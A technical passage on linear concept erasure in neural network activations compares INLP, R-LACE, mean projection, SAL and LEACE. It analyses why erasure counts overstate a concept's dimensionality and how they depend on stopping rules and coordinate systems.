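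*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the difference between class means as the concept's direction, and multiplies it by the inverse covariance only to measure accuracy. INLP deletes the decoding direction, but the concept disappears in one step only if that direction is the one along which the classes differ.

### From one round to two

Jin and colleagues proved a theorem about the erasure count based on this example. For X = (S + aN, N), the erasure count and the number of deleted dimensions are both one if a = 0 and two otherwise. The sufficient dimension and the minimum removal rank are one for every value of a.

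The sufficient dimension is constant at one because the single coordinate X·(1, −a) = S determines the label. The minimum removal rank is also constant at one, because deleting (1, 0) leaves only N, which meets even the strictest standard for removal, statistical independence from the label.

With an ordinary penalty, the first fitted direction is (1 + λ, −a), which is parallel to (1, 0) only if a = 0. For any other a, the line that remains after removing this direction still covaries with the label, so the next probe has a nonzero weight along it. Removing that line too leaves nothing of the two-dimensional space, so the count of removed directions is two.

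The theorem applies under specific conditions:

- The probe is a least-squares regressor with any finite penalty, including none, and it has access to the exact averages of the distribution instead of a sample. If there is no penalty, the covariance matrix has no inverse after the first deletion, and Jin and colleagues then choose the solution with the smallest weights.
- The procedure makes each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones and builds the projection from the whole set. The theorem doesn't cover multiplying together projections built from the raw weight vectors. With some penalties, that version can return to a direction it has already deleted and take more than two rounds.
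- The procedure stops when the new weights are exactly zero. A small enough cutoff on the length of the weight vector also works, but a cutoff on accuracy, R² or any other score doesn't.

The last condition is a serious restriction, because the published video counts used score cutoffs. After the first deletion, R² in the example is

(2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a² + λ)²).

With a = 0.1 and no penalty, R² is about 0.006 and the refitted accuracy is 53%. A rule that stopped below 55% accuracy would give a count of one, though the theorem's rule gives two. With a = 1 and no penalty, R² is 0.127, so a cutoff of 0.1 would allow a second round, but a penalty of λ = 1 would lower R² to 0.064 and end the procedure after one round. The theorem shows that a one-dimensional concept can produce a count of two, but not how far this effect raised the counts in actual networks.

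With more coordinates, the gap between the count and the concept's dimension can be much larger than one. For an unpenalised least-squares probe with exact averages, an invertible Σ and the theorem's stopping rule, the direction found in round k is a combination of Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. The procedure ends when δ is a combination of the deleted directions. This takes exactly as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal directions along which the class averages differ.

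Suppose two classes in a 768-dimensional layer follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The sufficient dimension and the minimum removal rank are then both one. If the layer has a different variance along every principal direction, and the mean difference has a nonzero component along each, the procedure takes 768 rounds. Most of those rounds might contribute so little that a rule based on scores would stop far earlier, but the exact count would depend only on the variances and the direction of the mean difference.

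### Logistic regression and support vector machines

The inverse-covariance formula is exact for least squares, but most probes in this literature are classifiers. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, unpenalized logistic regression with enough data arrives at the same direction. For other distributions, it may arrive at a different one. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the unpenalized weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes. A linear support vector machine, the main classifier in the original INLP experiments, maximizes this gap directly.

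*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* explains why deleting the widest-gap direction often achieves little. If we draw the smallest convex region around each class, this direction joins the two regions' nearest points, so it depends only on the outermost examples. Deleting it brings those two points together, so no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly any more. But this guarantees only that a classifier will make at least one error, and most examples in each class may still be far from the other class.

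The paper illustrates this with two datasets whose regions have the same outlines, so a support vector machine finds the same direction for both. When the points fill their regions evenly, removing that direction mixes the classes well. When the points cluster unevenly, a new classifier can still separate most of them. INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds to block linear classifiers for gender, while the paper's mean-difference projection needed one.

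### The GPT-2 gender puzzle

An informal experiment produced the same pattern in the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The experimenter collected sentences about men and women, recorded the activations between layers 23 and 24 of the 48-layer version, and trained a linear classifier that told the two groups apart with 95% accuracy. After the experimenter projected out that classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%. Removing a single direction with R-LACE, which trains the projection and the classifier against each other, lowered accuracy to about 50%.

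The single direction from R-LACE rules out the simplest explanation for the first result, that gender needs many dimensions at this layer. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so deleting one leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the other's length. If the average activations for men and women differed along the R-LACE direction, the first deletion left 80% of that difference.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, explains in a follow-up that the result seems odd because we picture the activations in two or three dimensions, as two clean clusters, one for each gender, with the classifier's direction running from one to the other. GPT-2's activations have 1,600 dimensions, which give a classifier many more ways to use small differences that this picture omits. Fabien also found that R-LACE could give different results when rerun on the same problem, so the similarity of 0.6 may not be a stable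 property of GPT-2.

The classifier's direction separates the groups cleanly, while the R-LACE direction has larger differences between them, and removing it changes the text GPT-2 generates much more. The first published explanation reversed the two directions because the titles of two plots had been swapped, an error the experimenter later corrected. The corrected version fits the inverse-covariance account, in which a probe reduces noise by using a direction with less distance between the class averages. The experimenter eventually adopted the related explanation in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

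In follow-up checks, the experimenter found the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics, so it isn't peculiar to gender. It also appeared in GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model that was probably trained without dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Dropout might have led GPT-2 to store spare copies, but it doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

Penalising large weights in the classifier made no noticeable difference, which fits the theory less well, because a strong enough penalty should turn the classifier's direction towards the mean difference. The penalty may have been too weak compared with the variances in GPT-2's activations, but we can't tell without knowing its size.

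The first author of the INLP paper replied that the gap between the two methods had also surprised the INLP researchers. Work on R-LACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but it turned out not to be optimal for classification. He added that INLP has to remove many dimensions even when the researcher measures accuracy on the training examples.

For a least-squares probe, the inverse-covariance algebra is exact if the means and covariances are computed from the training set. Deleting the fitted direction therefore leaves part of the training set's own mean difference behind, and the account predicts extra rounds of removal even on the training examples. Later probes therefore can't be succeeding only because the first direction was a poor estimate that didn't generalize to new examples.

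## Removing a concept with as few directions as possible

INLP chooses each direction by how well it predicts the concept. To find the minimum removal rank, it makes more sense to choose the direction whose removal most hurts the best refitted probe. For a yes-or-no concept, methods that work this way usually need one direction, even where INLP needs dozens. But this smaller number is also problematic, because it depends mostly on the label and very little on the network.

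### The R-LACE game

R-LACE trains a linear classifier with weights θ against a projection P that deletes k directions. Ravfogel and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ)).

Here xₙ is an activation and yₙ its label. The function g⁻¹ turns the classifier's score into a prediction, such as a probability, and the loss ℓ measures the error. Training adjusts θ to lower the total loss and P to raise it.

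The researcher sets k in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues advise taking the smallest k that maximises the loss, because removing more directions damages the representation for no benefit. If the search for P succeeds, this k is the minimum removal rank when undecodability is measured by the classifier's loss.

The search is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging one that deletes the first axis with one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both. R-LACE therefore allows all such averages during training. This set, called the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales one of its perpendicular axes, so 0 deletes the axis and 1 leaves it unchanged. In a space of D dimensions, the total for P should be D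 − k. The paper gives it as k, which is the total for the deleted part, I − P.

Training then alternates between the two sides:

1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. To do this, subtract the same amount from every eigenvalue and cut off the results at 0 and 1, choosing the amount that gives the right total.
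4. After many repetitions, turn P into a true projection by keeping the D − k axes with the largest eigenvalues.

This alternation is not guaranteed to converge, and in the experiments the loss did not converge smoothly. On word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 repetitions. After every 1,000 batches, they froze P and trained a classifier to convergence, and they kept the P that gave this classifier the highest loss. Success with k = 1 shows that one direction is enough for the classifiers and data tested, but failure would not show that more are needed, since the search might have missed a direction that works.

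### When repeated removal is optimal

For linear regression there is no need to search. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row and y the column of labels, both with their averages subtracted. Proposition 3.1 of the R-LACE paper gives the best projection as

P = I − (Xᵀy)(Xᵀy)ᵀ / (yᵀXXᵀy),

which deletes the covariance direction Xᵀy. The weights of the best regressor on the edited data are a matrix times PXᵀy. Since PXᵀy = 0, the weights are zero and the error equals the variance of y. No other projection can do more damage, because a regressor can always reach that error by setting θ = 0.

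The earlier Proposition 4.1 states that INLP does not find the smallest set of directions for this loss, because its first direction is the best regressor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

INLP is optimal when each direction θ is chosen to maximise a Rayleigh quotient, θᵀAθ / θᵀθ, where A is a symmetric matrix (Proposition 4.2). Partial least squares, for example, uses A = XᵀyyᵀX to find the direction along which activations covary most with the label. The best direction is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Removing it leaves the other eigenvectors unchanged, so removing the best direction k times gives the same result as choosing the best k together.

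With a single column of labels, XᵀyyᵀX has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, Xᵀy. An INLP loop that used partial least squares would therefore finish after one round.

### One direction for gender

Ravfogel and colleagues have no such proof for classification, so they tested that case on gender. They took GloVe vectors for words with a strong male or female association, which a linear classifier could separate perfectly. After R-LACE removed k directions, accuracy was close to 50% for every k from 1 to 20. With INLP, accuracy was still above chance after it removed 20 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed deleting the principal directions of the differences between gendered word pairs, but deleting up to ten of these did not significantly change accuracy.

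They also used BERT's representations of short biographies, reduced to 300 dimensions. One version of BERT kept its pretrained weights, and they had fine-tuned the other to predict each person's profession.

| Edit | Gender accuracy, frozen | Profession accuracy, frozen | Gender accuracy, further trained | Profession accuracy, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 96.89% | 85.12% |
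| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 54.59% | 85.09% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 54.33% | 85.04% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 93.52% | 85.12% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 53.04% | 84.98% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.52% accuracy. In the frozen model, removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender as well as removing 100 with INLP, and it reduced profession accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. In the further-trained model, profession accuracy barely fell with either method, so good performance on a task doesn't show that an edit was small.

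These results led Ravfogel and colleagues to revise the INLP paper's claim that gender needs many directions. They now described it as a hypothesis, and reported that removing one direction was enough to eliminate the gender information that linear classifiers could use.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested deletion on grey-scale images of faces, 50 pixels by 50, treating each image as a vector with 2,500 coordinates and using labels such as "glasses", "smile" and "beard". For each of six labels, deleting one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of always guessing the more common answer. For glasses, that direction is a weighted combination of the many pixels that carry information about them. After the deletion, every image had the same value on that combination, and something like sunglasses appeared on all the faces.

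### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got similar results without any search. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction of the difference between the two class means, so the means coincide afterwards. For K classes, it removes K − 1 such directions.

On word vectors with male and female associations, one mean projection lowered linear classification accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With neutral words as a third class, where chance is 33.3%, removing two mean differences lowered accuracy to 34.18%, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. The number of rounds INLP needs differs between papers. In the R-LACE experiments on similar word lists, accuracy was still above chance after INLP removed 20 directions.

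Mean projection also disturbed the other words less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, and found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while INLP changed 43.

On some tests, though, INLP's 35 rounds seemed to improve the word vectors. For example, on SimLex-999, which compares the similarity of word vectors with people's similarity ratings for the same words, INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. The extra rounds may have removed traces of gender that mean projection missed.

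Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the extra INLP rounds with random deletions, drawn from the directions in which the data vary, and repeated the experiment 500 times. Mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave an average correlation of 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's result. Eight INLP rounds followed by 27 random deletions gave 0.486. Using only random deletions, 35 in total, gave 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions.

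A test of stereotyped associations gave a similar result. Random deletions after mean projection lowered the scores to roughly INLP's level, or closer to zero in one case where INLP had overshot. In this test, however, random deletions alone slightly increased most of the scores, so a deletion aimed at gender had to come first.

INLP's later directions may still correlate with gender. But if replacing them with random directions gives similar results on these tests, the results are not evidence that the later directions are further dimensions of gender.

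### Why equal averages block linear predictors

Shao, Ziser and Cohen developed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which can handle labels with more than two values. SAL computes the cross-covariance matrix C between activations and labels, with a row for each activation coordinate and a column for each class. The left singular vectors of C are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly they covary with the label, and SAL removes the first n of them from the activations. When a yes-or-no label is coded as a single column, C has only one left singular vector with a nonzero singular value. This vector is the mean-difference direction, so SAL and mean projection make the same edit.

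Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that deleting all the singular vectors with nonzero singular values is enough. Their theorem states that no linear predictor, meaning one of the form b + Wh, can beat the best constant prediction on any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error, the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

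One half of the proof has three steps:

1. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction.
2. The average prediction for class j is b + Wμⱼ. If every class has the same average μ, this equals b + Wμ for all of them.
3. The predictor's total loss is therefore at least that of always predicting b + Wμ, which is a constant.

The other half follows from logistic regression. For a yes-or-no label, the best constant prediction is p, the fraction of inputs with label 1. With all the weights at zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

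E[(p − y)h] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the averages differ, the gradient isn't zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss. The gradient is the negative of the cross-covariance, so the averages are equal exactly when the cross-covariance is zero.

### LEACE

Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. With a yes-or-no label and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

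h' = h − δ · w·(h − μ) / (w·δ),

where δ is the mean difference and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the least-squares probe's direction. LEACE therefore uses the best linear predictor to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the mean difference. INLP uses the probe's direction for both purposes, and mean projection uses the mean difference for both.

In the earlier example X = (S + N, N), the label is the sign of S, the probe's direction is (1, −1), and the mean difference lies along (1, 0).

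| Edit | Measures position along | Subtracts along | What remains | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | 0.5 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, N) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (N, N) | 1 |

INLP makes the smallest change, but it leaves S in both coordinates. LEACE subtracts exactly S and keeps the noise in the first coordinate, while mean projection removes that noise. All three edits have rank one.

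Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE on BERT's representations of biographies, at ranks from 1 to 100. Only LEACE reached random accuracy with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

Edits of equal rank can also damage a model by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured its prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, although both methods delete the same number of dimensions per layer, equal to the rank of the cross-covariance. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the error at 0.69.

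### The ceiling of K − 1

Belrose and colleagues' result determines the minimum removal rank when removal means that no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. Let T be the matrix that performs the edit, and let C be the cross-covariance matrix between the original activations and the label. The edited activations have zero cross-covariance with the label exactly when TC = 0. Then (I − T)C = C, so the rank of I − T must be at least the rank of C. Projecting out the columns of C achieves this rank, so the minimum removal rank equals the rank of C.

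For K classes, column j of C is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the fraction of inputs in class j and μ is the overall average. The columns sum to zero because the average of the class averages, weighted by pⱼ, is μ. At most K − 1 of them can therefore be independent, so the minimum removal rank is at most K − 1. For a binary label, this minimum is one whenever the class averages differ, which they practically always do in real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same limit for LEACE, which removes at most one direction for a binary concept.

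For numerical labels the ceiling is the number of label coordinates, but the guarantee covers only squared error. The ceilings are far below the published removal counts:

| Study | Label | Dimensions in the published count | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | 12 coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 11 |
| Elazar and colleagues | 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags | 585 | 44 |
| Belrose and colleagues | 18 coarse part-of-speech tags | 360 | 17 |
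| Elazar and colleagues | Start of a phrase | 35 | 1 |
| Joseph and colleagues, layer 8 | Direction of motion, as sine and cosine | 136 | 2 |
| Joseph and colleagues, layer 8 | Speed | 28 | 1 |

A round of INLP with one classifier row per class can remove K dimensions, which exceeds the ceiling of K − 1. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment with 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common tag. The ceiling is exact only for the data used to compute the averages, and some information can remain in new examples.

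### Is the minimum removal rank a dimensionality?

There are good reasons to treat the smallest number of directions that must be removed to erase a concept as a measure of its dimensionality. The number has an exact definition, and once the standard for erasure is fixed, it doesn't depend on the probe's penalty or on a rule for ending the loop. Jin and colleagues point out that setting this standard means choosing which classifiers the edit must block, how to measure their loss and what baseline to compare them with. A researcher can still state those choices in a sentence.

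With more than two classes, the number of directions can also reflect how the network arranges the classes. Suppose a label has seven values, such as the days of the week. The rank is one if the seven average activations lie on a straight line, two if they lie on a circle, and six if they point in unrelated directions. In a finite sample, noise almost always raises the rank to its maximum, so the researcher has to decide which singular values are too small to count.

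The case against using minimum removal rank to measure dimensionality is strongest for yes-or-no labels, which make up much of this literature. The rank is one for gender in word vectors, gender in BERT and glasses in a photograph, so it can't be used to compare these concepts. It also can't be used to tell how many directions carry a concept, because it is one whether a label is stored once in the network, stored twice, or spread faintly across hundreds of pixels.

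Jin and colleagues add that cancelling a rank-one cross-covariance doesn't prove that the deleted direction contained all the activations' information about the label. The rank can be smaller than the sufficient dimension, as in the earlier same-sign example, where the rank is zero and the sufficient dimension is two.

The rank can also be larger than the sufficient dimension. Let the label s be −1, 0 or 1, treated as three classes, and let h = (s, s²). The first coordinate determines the label, so the sufficient dimension is one. But the class averages are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't lie on a line, so the rank is two.

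The minimum removal rank is therefore a more precise measure than the erasure count of how many directions must be removed. For labels with many classes, it also describes how the class averages are arranged. However, it does not estimate how many directions carry the concept.

### Equal averages don't guarantee chance accuracy

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each point falls, whereas points farther away have more influence on an average.

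Suppose that two classes are equally common and the activation has one coordinate, x. Class 0 sits at −1 or 1 with equal probability. Class 1 sits at −3 with probability 0.1 and at 1/3 with probability 0.9. The average of class 0 is zero, and so is that of class 1:

0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × (1/3) = 0.

No linear predictor can beat a constant here on any convex loss, so the minimum removal rank by that standard is zero. Yet the rule "class 1 if x is above 0" correctly classifies 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, for 70% accuracy overall. The rule "class 1 if x is below 2/3" correctly classifies all of class 1 and half of class 0, for 75% overall.

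Whether a refitted probe would find such a rule depends on how the researcher trains it. Logistic regression, given the exact distribution, puts zero weight on x, because improving the fit at 1/3 worsens the fit at −3 by a larger amount. With the hinge loss, many small weights give the same loss as the constant prediction, including some that produce the 70% rule. A support vector machine with no penalty on its weights could therefore learn that rule, but any penalty would make it choose zero weight instead.

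A few distant points can make the gap much larger. Suppose class 0 is at −1 with probability 0.99 and at 99 with probability 0.01, and class 1 is its mirror image. Both averages are zero, but the rule "class 1 if x is above 0" is right 99% of the time. Accuracy this high requires lopsided classes. If each class is symmetric around the shared average, at least half of one class must lie on the wrong side of any linear boundary, so a linear rule can't exceed 75%.

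Deleting x would remove everything in these one-dimensional examples, but with more dimensions, one deletion may not be enough. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that there are two-class datasets in d dimensions where, whichever single direction is deleted, some linear classifier makes at most m/d errors, rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class. For 300 dimensions and two classes of 7,500 words, the bound is 25 errors in 15,000. The minimum removal rank of a yes-or-no label, judged by accuracy, can therefore be greater than one.

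Their construction splits one class equally among the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and clusters the other tightly around a point far off to the side. Even if a deletion moves the second class to the centre of the simplex, a flat boundary can still separate it from all but one of the corners.

They also proposed replacing each average with a Tukey median, a central point that outliers hardly affect. In the worst case, deleting the direction between the two medians guarantees nearly as many errors as deleting any single direction can. But that is only about one error for every d points in the smaller class, and finding the medians takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

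*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even when classes have equal averages, a linear score can also be informative under AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. In the first example above, −x has an AUROC of 0.55 for class 1, where chance is 0.5. In the gender experiments with word vectors and BERT, accuracy fell to about chance after one deletion, so this doesn't seem to have mattered there. A researcher can find out whether it matters in a given case only by refitting a probe and reporting its accuracy.

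### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

Much of the concept can remain even when every linear classifier is at chance. After R-LACE brought linear accuracy on the word vectors to about 50%, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy. A small neural network reached 81.6% after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP's 35 rounds, so the extra deletions gave no additional protection on this test.

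Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used the same kind of game to try to remove this remainder. A kernel classifier is linear in a larger set of features computed from the activation, such as the products of pairs of coordinates. After a linear removal from GloVe and BERT representations, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy. They therefore played the R-LACE game in the larger feature space and deleted one direction there. They then trained a small neural network to imitate the deletion in the original activation space.

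The edit stopped classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering the concept, but classifiers with other kernels still recovered it. The single deleted direction is in the larger feature space, so it can't be counted as one dimension of the activations.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to projecting the activations themselves, but with a much stricter target than equal class averages. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same for every class. It measures the difference between distributions with a quantity that, for the Gaussian kernel they use, is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because the search alone may leave the class averages slightly different, one version first removes K − 1 dimensions with an adapted form of LEACE, then searches for further dimensions to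 remove.

This target can require removing more than K − 1 dimensions. Suppose that both classes in a 768-dimensional layer follow normal distributions with the same average, each with equal spread in every direction, but one class is twice as spread out as the other. The equal-averages standard would require no removal. To make the two distributions identical, an edit would have to delete all 768 dimensions, since the spread differs along every one. Saillenfest and Lemberger let the researcher choose how many dimensions to delete. They say that no number is best for every purpose, because deleting more of the concept means keeping less of everything else.

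## How the count depends on the coordinate system

Rewriting the same activations in new coordinates can change the erasure count, even when the rewriting is linear and reversible and so loses no information. This is because projecting out a direction depends on which directions are perpendicular, and a change of coordinates can alter that. The sufficient dimension, the rank of the cross-covariance and the minimum removal rank all stay the same under a linear, reversible rewriting.

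### The same predictions, different right angles

Let x be an activation written as a row, let A be an invertible matrix, and let z = xA be the same activation in new coordinates. A probe with weights w outputs xw. In the new coordinates, the weights w_z = A⁻¹w give the same output, because

zw_z = xAA⁻¹w = xw.

Every linear probe therefore has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. The mean difference δ, written as a row, becomes δA, while the probe's weights change by the inverse of A. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers often treat probe weights and displacements as the same kind of object because software stores both as lists of d numbers. A probe and a mean difference that are parallel in one coordinate system can point in different directions in another.

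Now suppose that a researcher converts x to the new coordinates, projects out w_z there, and converts the result back. Carrying out the three steps in order gives the formula that Jin and colleagues use:

x' = xA(I − w_z w_zᵀ / (w_zᵀw_z))A⁻¹.

Substituting w_z = A⁻¹w and writing M = (AAᵀ)⁻¹ turns this into

x' = x − (xw)wᵀM / (wᵀMw).

The ordinary edit in the original coordinates is x' = x − (xw)wᵀ / (wᵀw). Both edits compute xw, but they subtract it along different directions, wᵀM and wᵀ. They agree for every probe only if M is a multiple of the identity, meaning A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space.

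The earlier example X = (S + aN, N) is a rewriting of (S, N) by a shear, a map that adds a multiple of one coordinate to another. In the coordinates (S, N), the probe's direction is (1, 0), and deleting it leaves (0, N). With a = 1, the matrix M has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so wᵀM = (2, −1). Making the edit in the sheared coordinates and converting back gives

(S, N) − S(2, −1)/2 = (0, N + S/2).

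The edit removes S from the first coordinate but adds half of it to the second, so a refitted probe can still decode S. This is how a shear raises the count from one to two in Jin and colleagues' first theorem.

### From r dimensions to 2r

Their Theorem 2 covers probes with several outputs, such as the sine-and-cosine probe in the video study. Let S and N each consist of r independent standard normal variables, and let S be the label. The activation is X = (S + aN, N), which has 2r coordinates. In each round, a least-squares probe with exact averages predicts all r labels, and the procedure deletes every direction the probe uses. It stops when the cross-covariance between the remaining activation and the label is zero.

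If a = 0, the first round deletes S and leaves N, so the procedure removes r dimensions. For any other a, the probe computes S by subtracting a times the last r coordinates from the first r. The perpendicular directions, which survive the deletion, carry

aS + (1 + a²)N.

All r components of S are still present here, so the second probe again uses r independent directions. Deleting them brings the removed rank to 2r, the dimension of the whole space. The minimum removal rank is r throughout, equal to the rank of the cross-covariance. For a probe with two outputs, the shear raises the removed rank from two to four.

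In this example the rank can at most double, because the space has no more dimensions to remove. Jin and colleagues also ran a test with more dimensions. They started from eight independent normal variables H₁, …, H₈, used H₁ and 0.7H₂ as the labels, and mixed the eight coordinates with random invertible maps. In each round they deleted the leading direction of the fitted probe, until the cross-covariance was zero to within numerical precision.

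The distortion in each map was measured by its condition number κ, the ratio of the map's greatest stretch to its least. Under orthogonal maps, which have κ = 1, the count was two, equal to the sufficient dimension and the minimum removal rank. At κ = 3, 10, 100 and 1,000, the count was eight, the dimension of the whole space, for all 50 maps tested at each value. A fairly mild distortion was therefore enough to produce this result. The stopping rule contributes to it, because removal continues as long as any covariance remains, however faint.

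### Re-running the video protocol

The published video counts came from finite samples and a score-based stopping rule, so Jin and colleagues repeated that protocol on artificial data. They drew random angles θ, set S = (sin θ, cos θ), and drew two noise coordinates N with the same variance as the coordinates of S. The activation was again (S + aN, N), so both the sufficient dimension and the minimum removal rank were two.

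The runs used the training settings of Joseph and colleagues, including the Adam optimiser, 100 passes through the data, and one fixed split into training and test examples. They followed the stopping rule from the video study's appendix, with its R² cutoff of 0.1, and were limited to eight rounds. With 4,000 examples, all 20 unsheared runs stopped after one round, and all 20 runs at a = 1 lasted at least two rounds.

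Theorem 2's algebra also predicts how well the second probe should do. The remaining coordinates carry aS + (1 + a²)N, so with exact averages and a negligible penalty,

R² = a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²).

| Shear a | Predicted R² after one deletion | Measured average R² | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.002 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 5.90 |

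The predictions are close to the measurements. They also explain why all 20 runs at a = 0.25 stopped after one round, since the predicted R² there is 0.05, below the cutoff. By this formula, the second probe passes the cutoff only if a is between about 0.38 and 2.62. A much stronger shear would therefore bring the count back down to one, because it would leave too little predictable signal after the first deletion.

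At a = 1, the average count is 5.75 rounds, which at Joseph and colleagues' two dimensions per round would imply 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four. This happens because their protocol multiplies the projections together without first making each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a new probe can give weight to directions already deleted. If the new weights mix deleted and surviving directions, projecting them out can tilt the data without reducing the number of dimensions the data span.

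Jin and colleagues' measurements agree with this. At a = 1, the edited data still spanned about two dimensions at the end of the runs. The original video study describes the same multiplication of projections, so its count of two dimensions per round may also exceed the number it removed. The artificial data cannot show by how much. Joseph and colleagues also don't report the batch size they used with Adam, but the difference between a = 0 and a = 1 held for all three batch sizes that Jin and colleagues tried.

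### Hand contact in V-JEPA 2

To look for the same effect in a trained network, Jin and colleagues used photographs from the 100DOH dataset, labelled by whether a hand is touching something. They took 1,024-dimensional activations from layer 21 of V-JEPA 2, averaged them over image positions, and changed their coordinates with linear maps fixed in advance. These maps stretched some directions more than others, and the team used five maps for each condition number.

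In each coordinate system, they first restandardized the rewritten coordinates, giving each one mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Many researchers do this routinely, and it would cancel any map that only rescaled individual coordinates. They then removed ten directions found by logistic regression, converted the edited activations back to the original coordinates, and trained new probes there, so that the probes were always trained under the same conditions.

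| Condition number of the map | AUROC after ten removals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.853 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 |

Before the removals, the maps made no difference to the predictions. After ten removals, the gap between condition numbers 1 and 10 was 0.192, with a 95% interval of 0.110 to 0.275 from resampling the source videos. The five maps stayed fixed during resampling, so the interval doesn't show how a typical map would behave.

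These probes all used a penalty chosen before the removals, which might have suited some edits better than others. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test within the 1,600 training images. They divided the images into three groups that shared no source video. They used the first group to find the directions, the second to train and tune new probes for each combination of map and number of removals, and the third to test those probes. They repeated this with five different divisions.

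Before any removal, AUROC was 0.822 in every coordinate system. After ten removals, it averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 under the five maps with κ = 10. AUROC was higher in the rewritten coordinates in all 25 combinations of map and division, by 0.075 to 0.155. The gap was already 0.033 after one removal.

Rotations had no such effect. Under 20 random orthogonal maps, the results matched the originals at every step, with predictions differing by at most 0.000004. This follows from the mapped-back formula, since M is the identity for an orthogonal map, but it also requires a probe that treats all directions alike. Jin and colleagues ran the LBFGS solver deterministically. Adam, the optimiser in the video study, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. In one experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed the matrix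 that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same matrix apart from rounding error. A count based on Adam probes could therefore vary somewhat even under rotations.

The tests show that removing the same number of directions from the same activations can leave quite different amounts of information, depending on the coordinate system. None of these numbers is a count of the concept's dimensions. Jin and colleagues tried a stopping rule on the contact data, but they did not use the results because, with 200 validation images, the rule had almost no power to show that a probe was at chance.

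### Carrying the metric along

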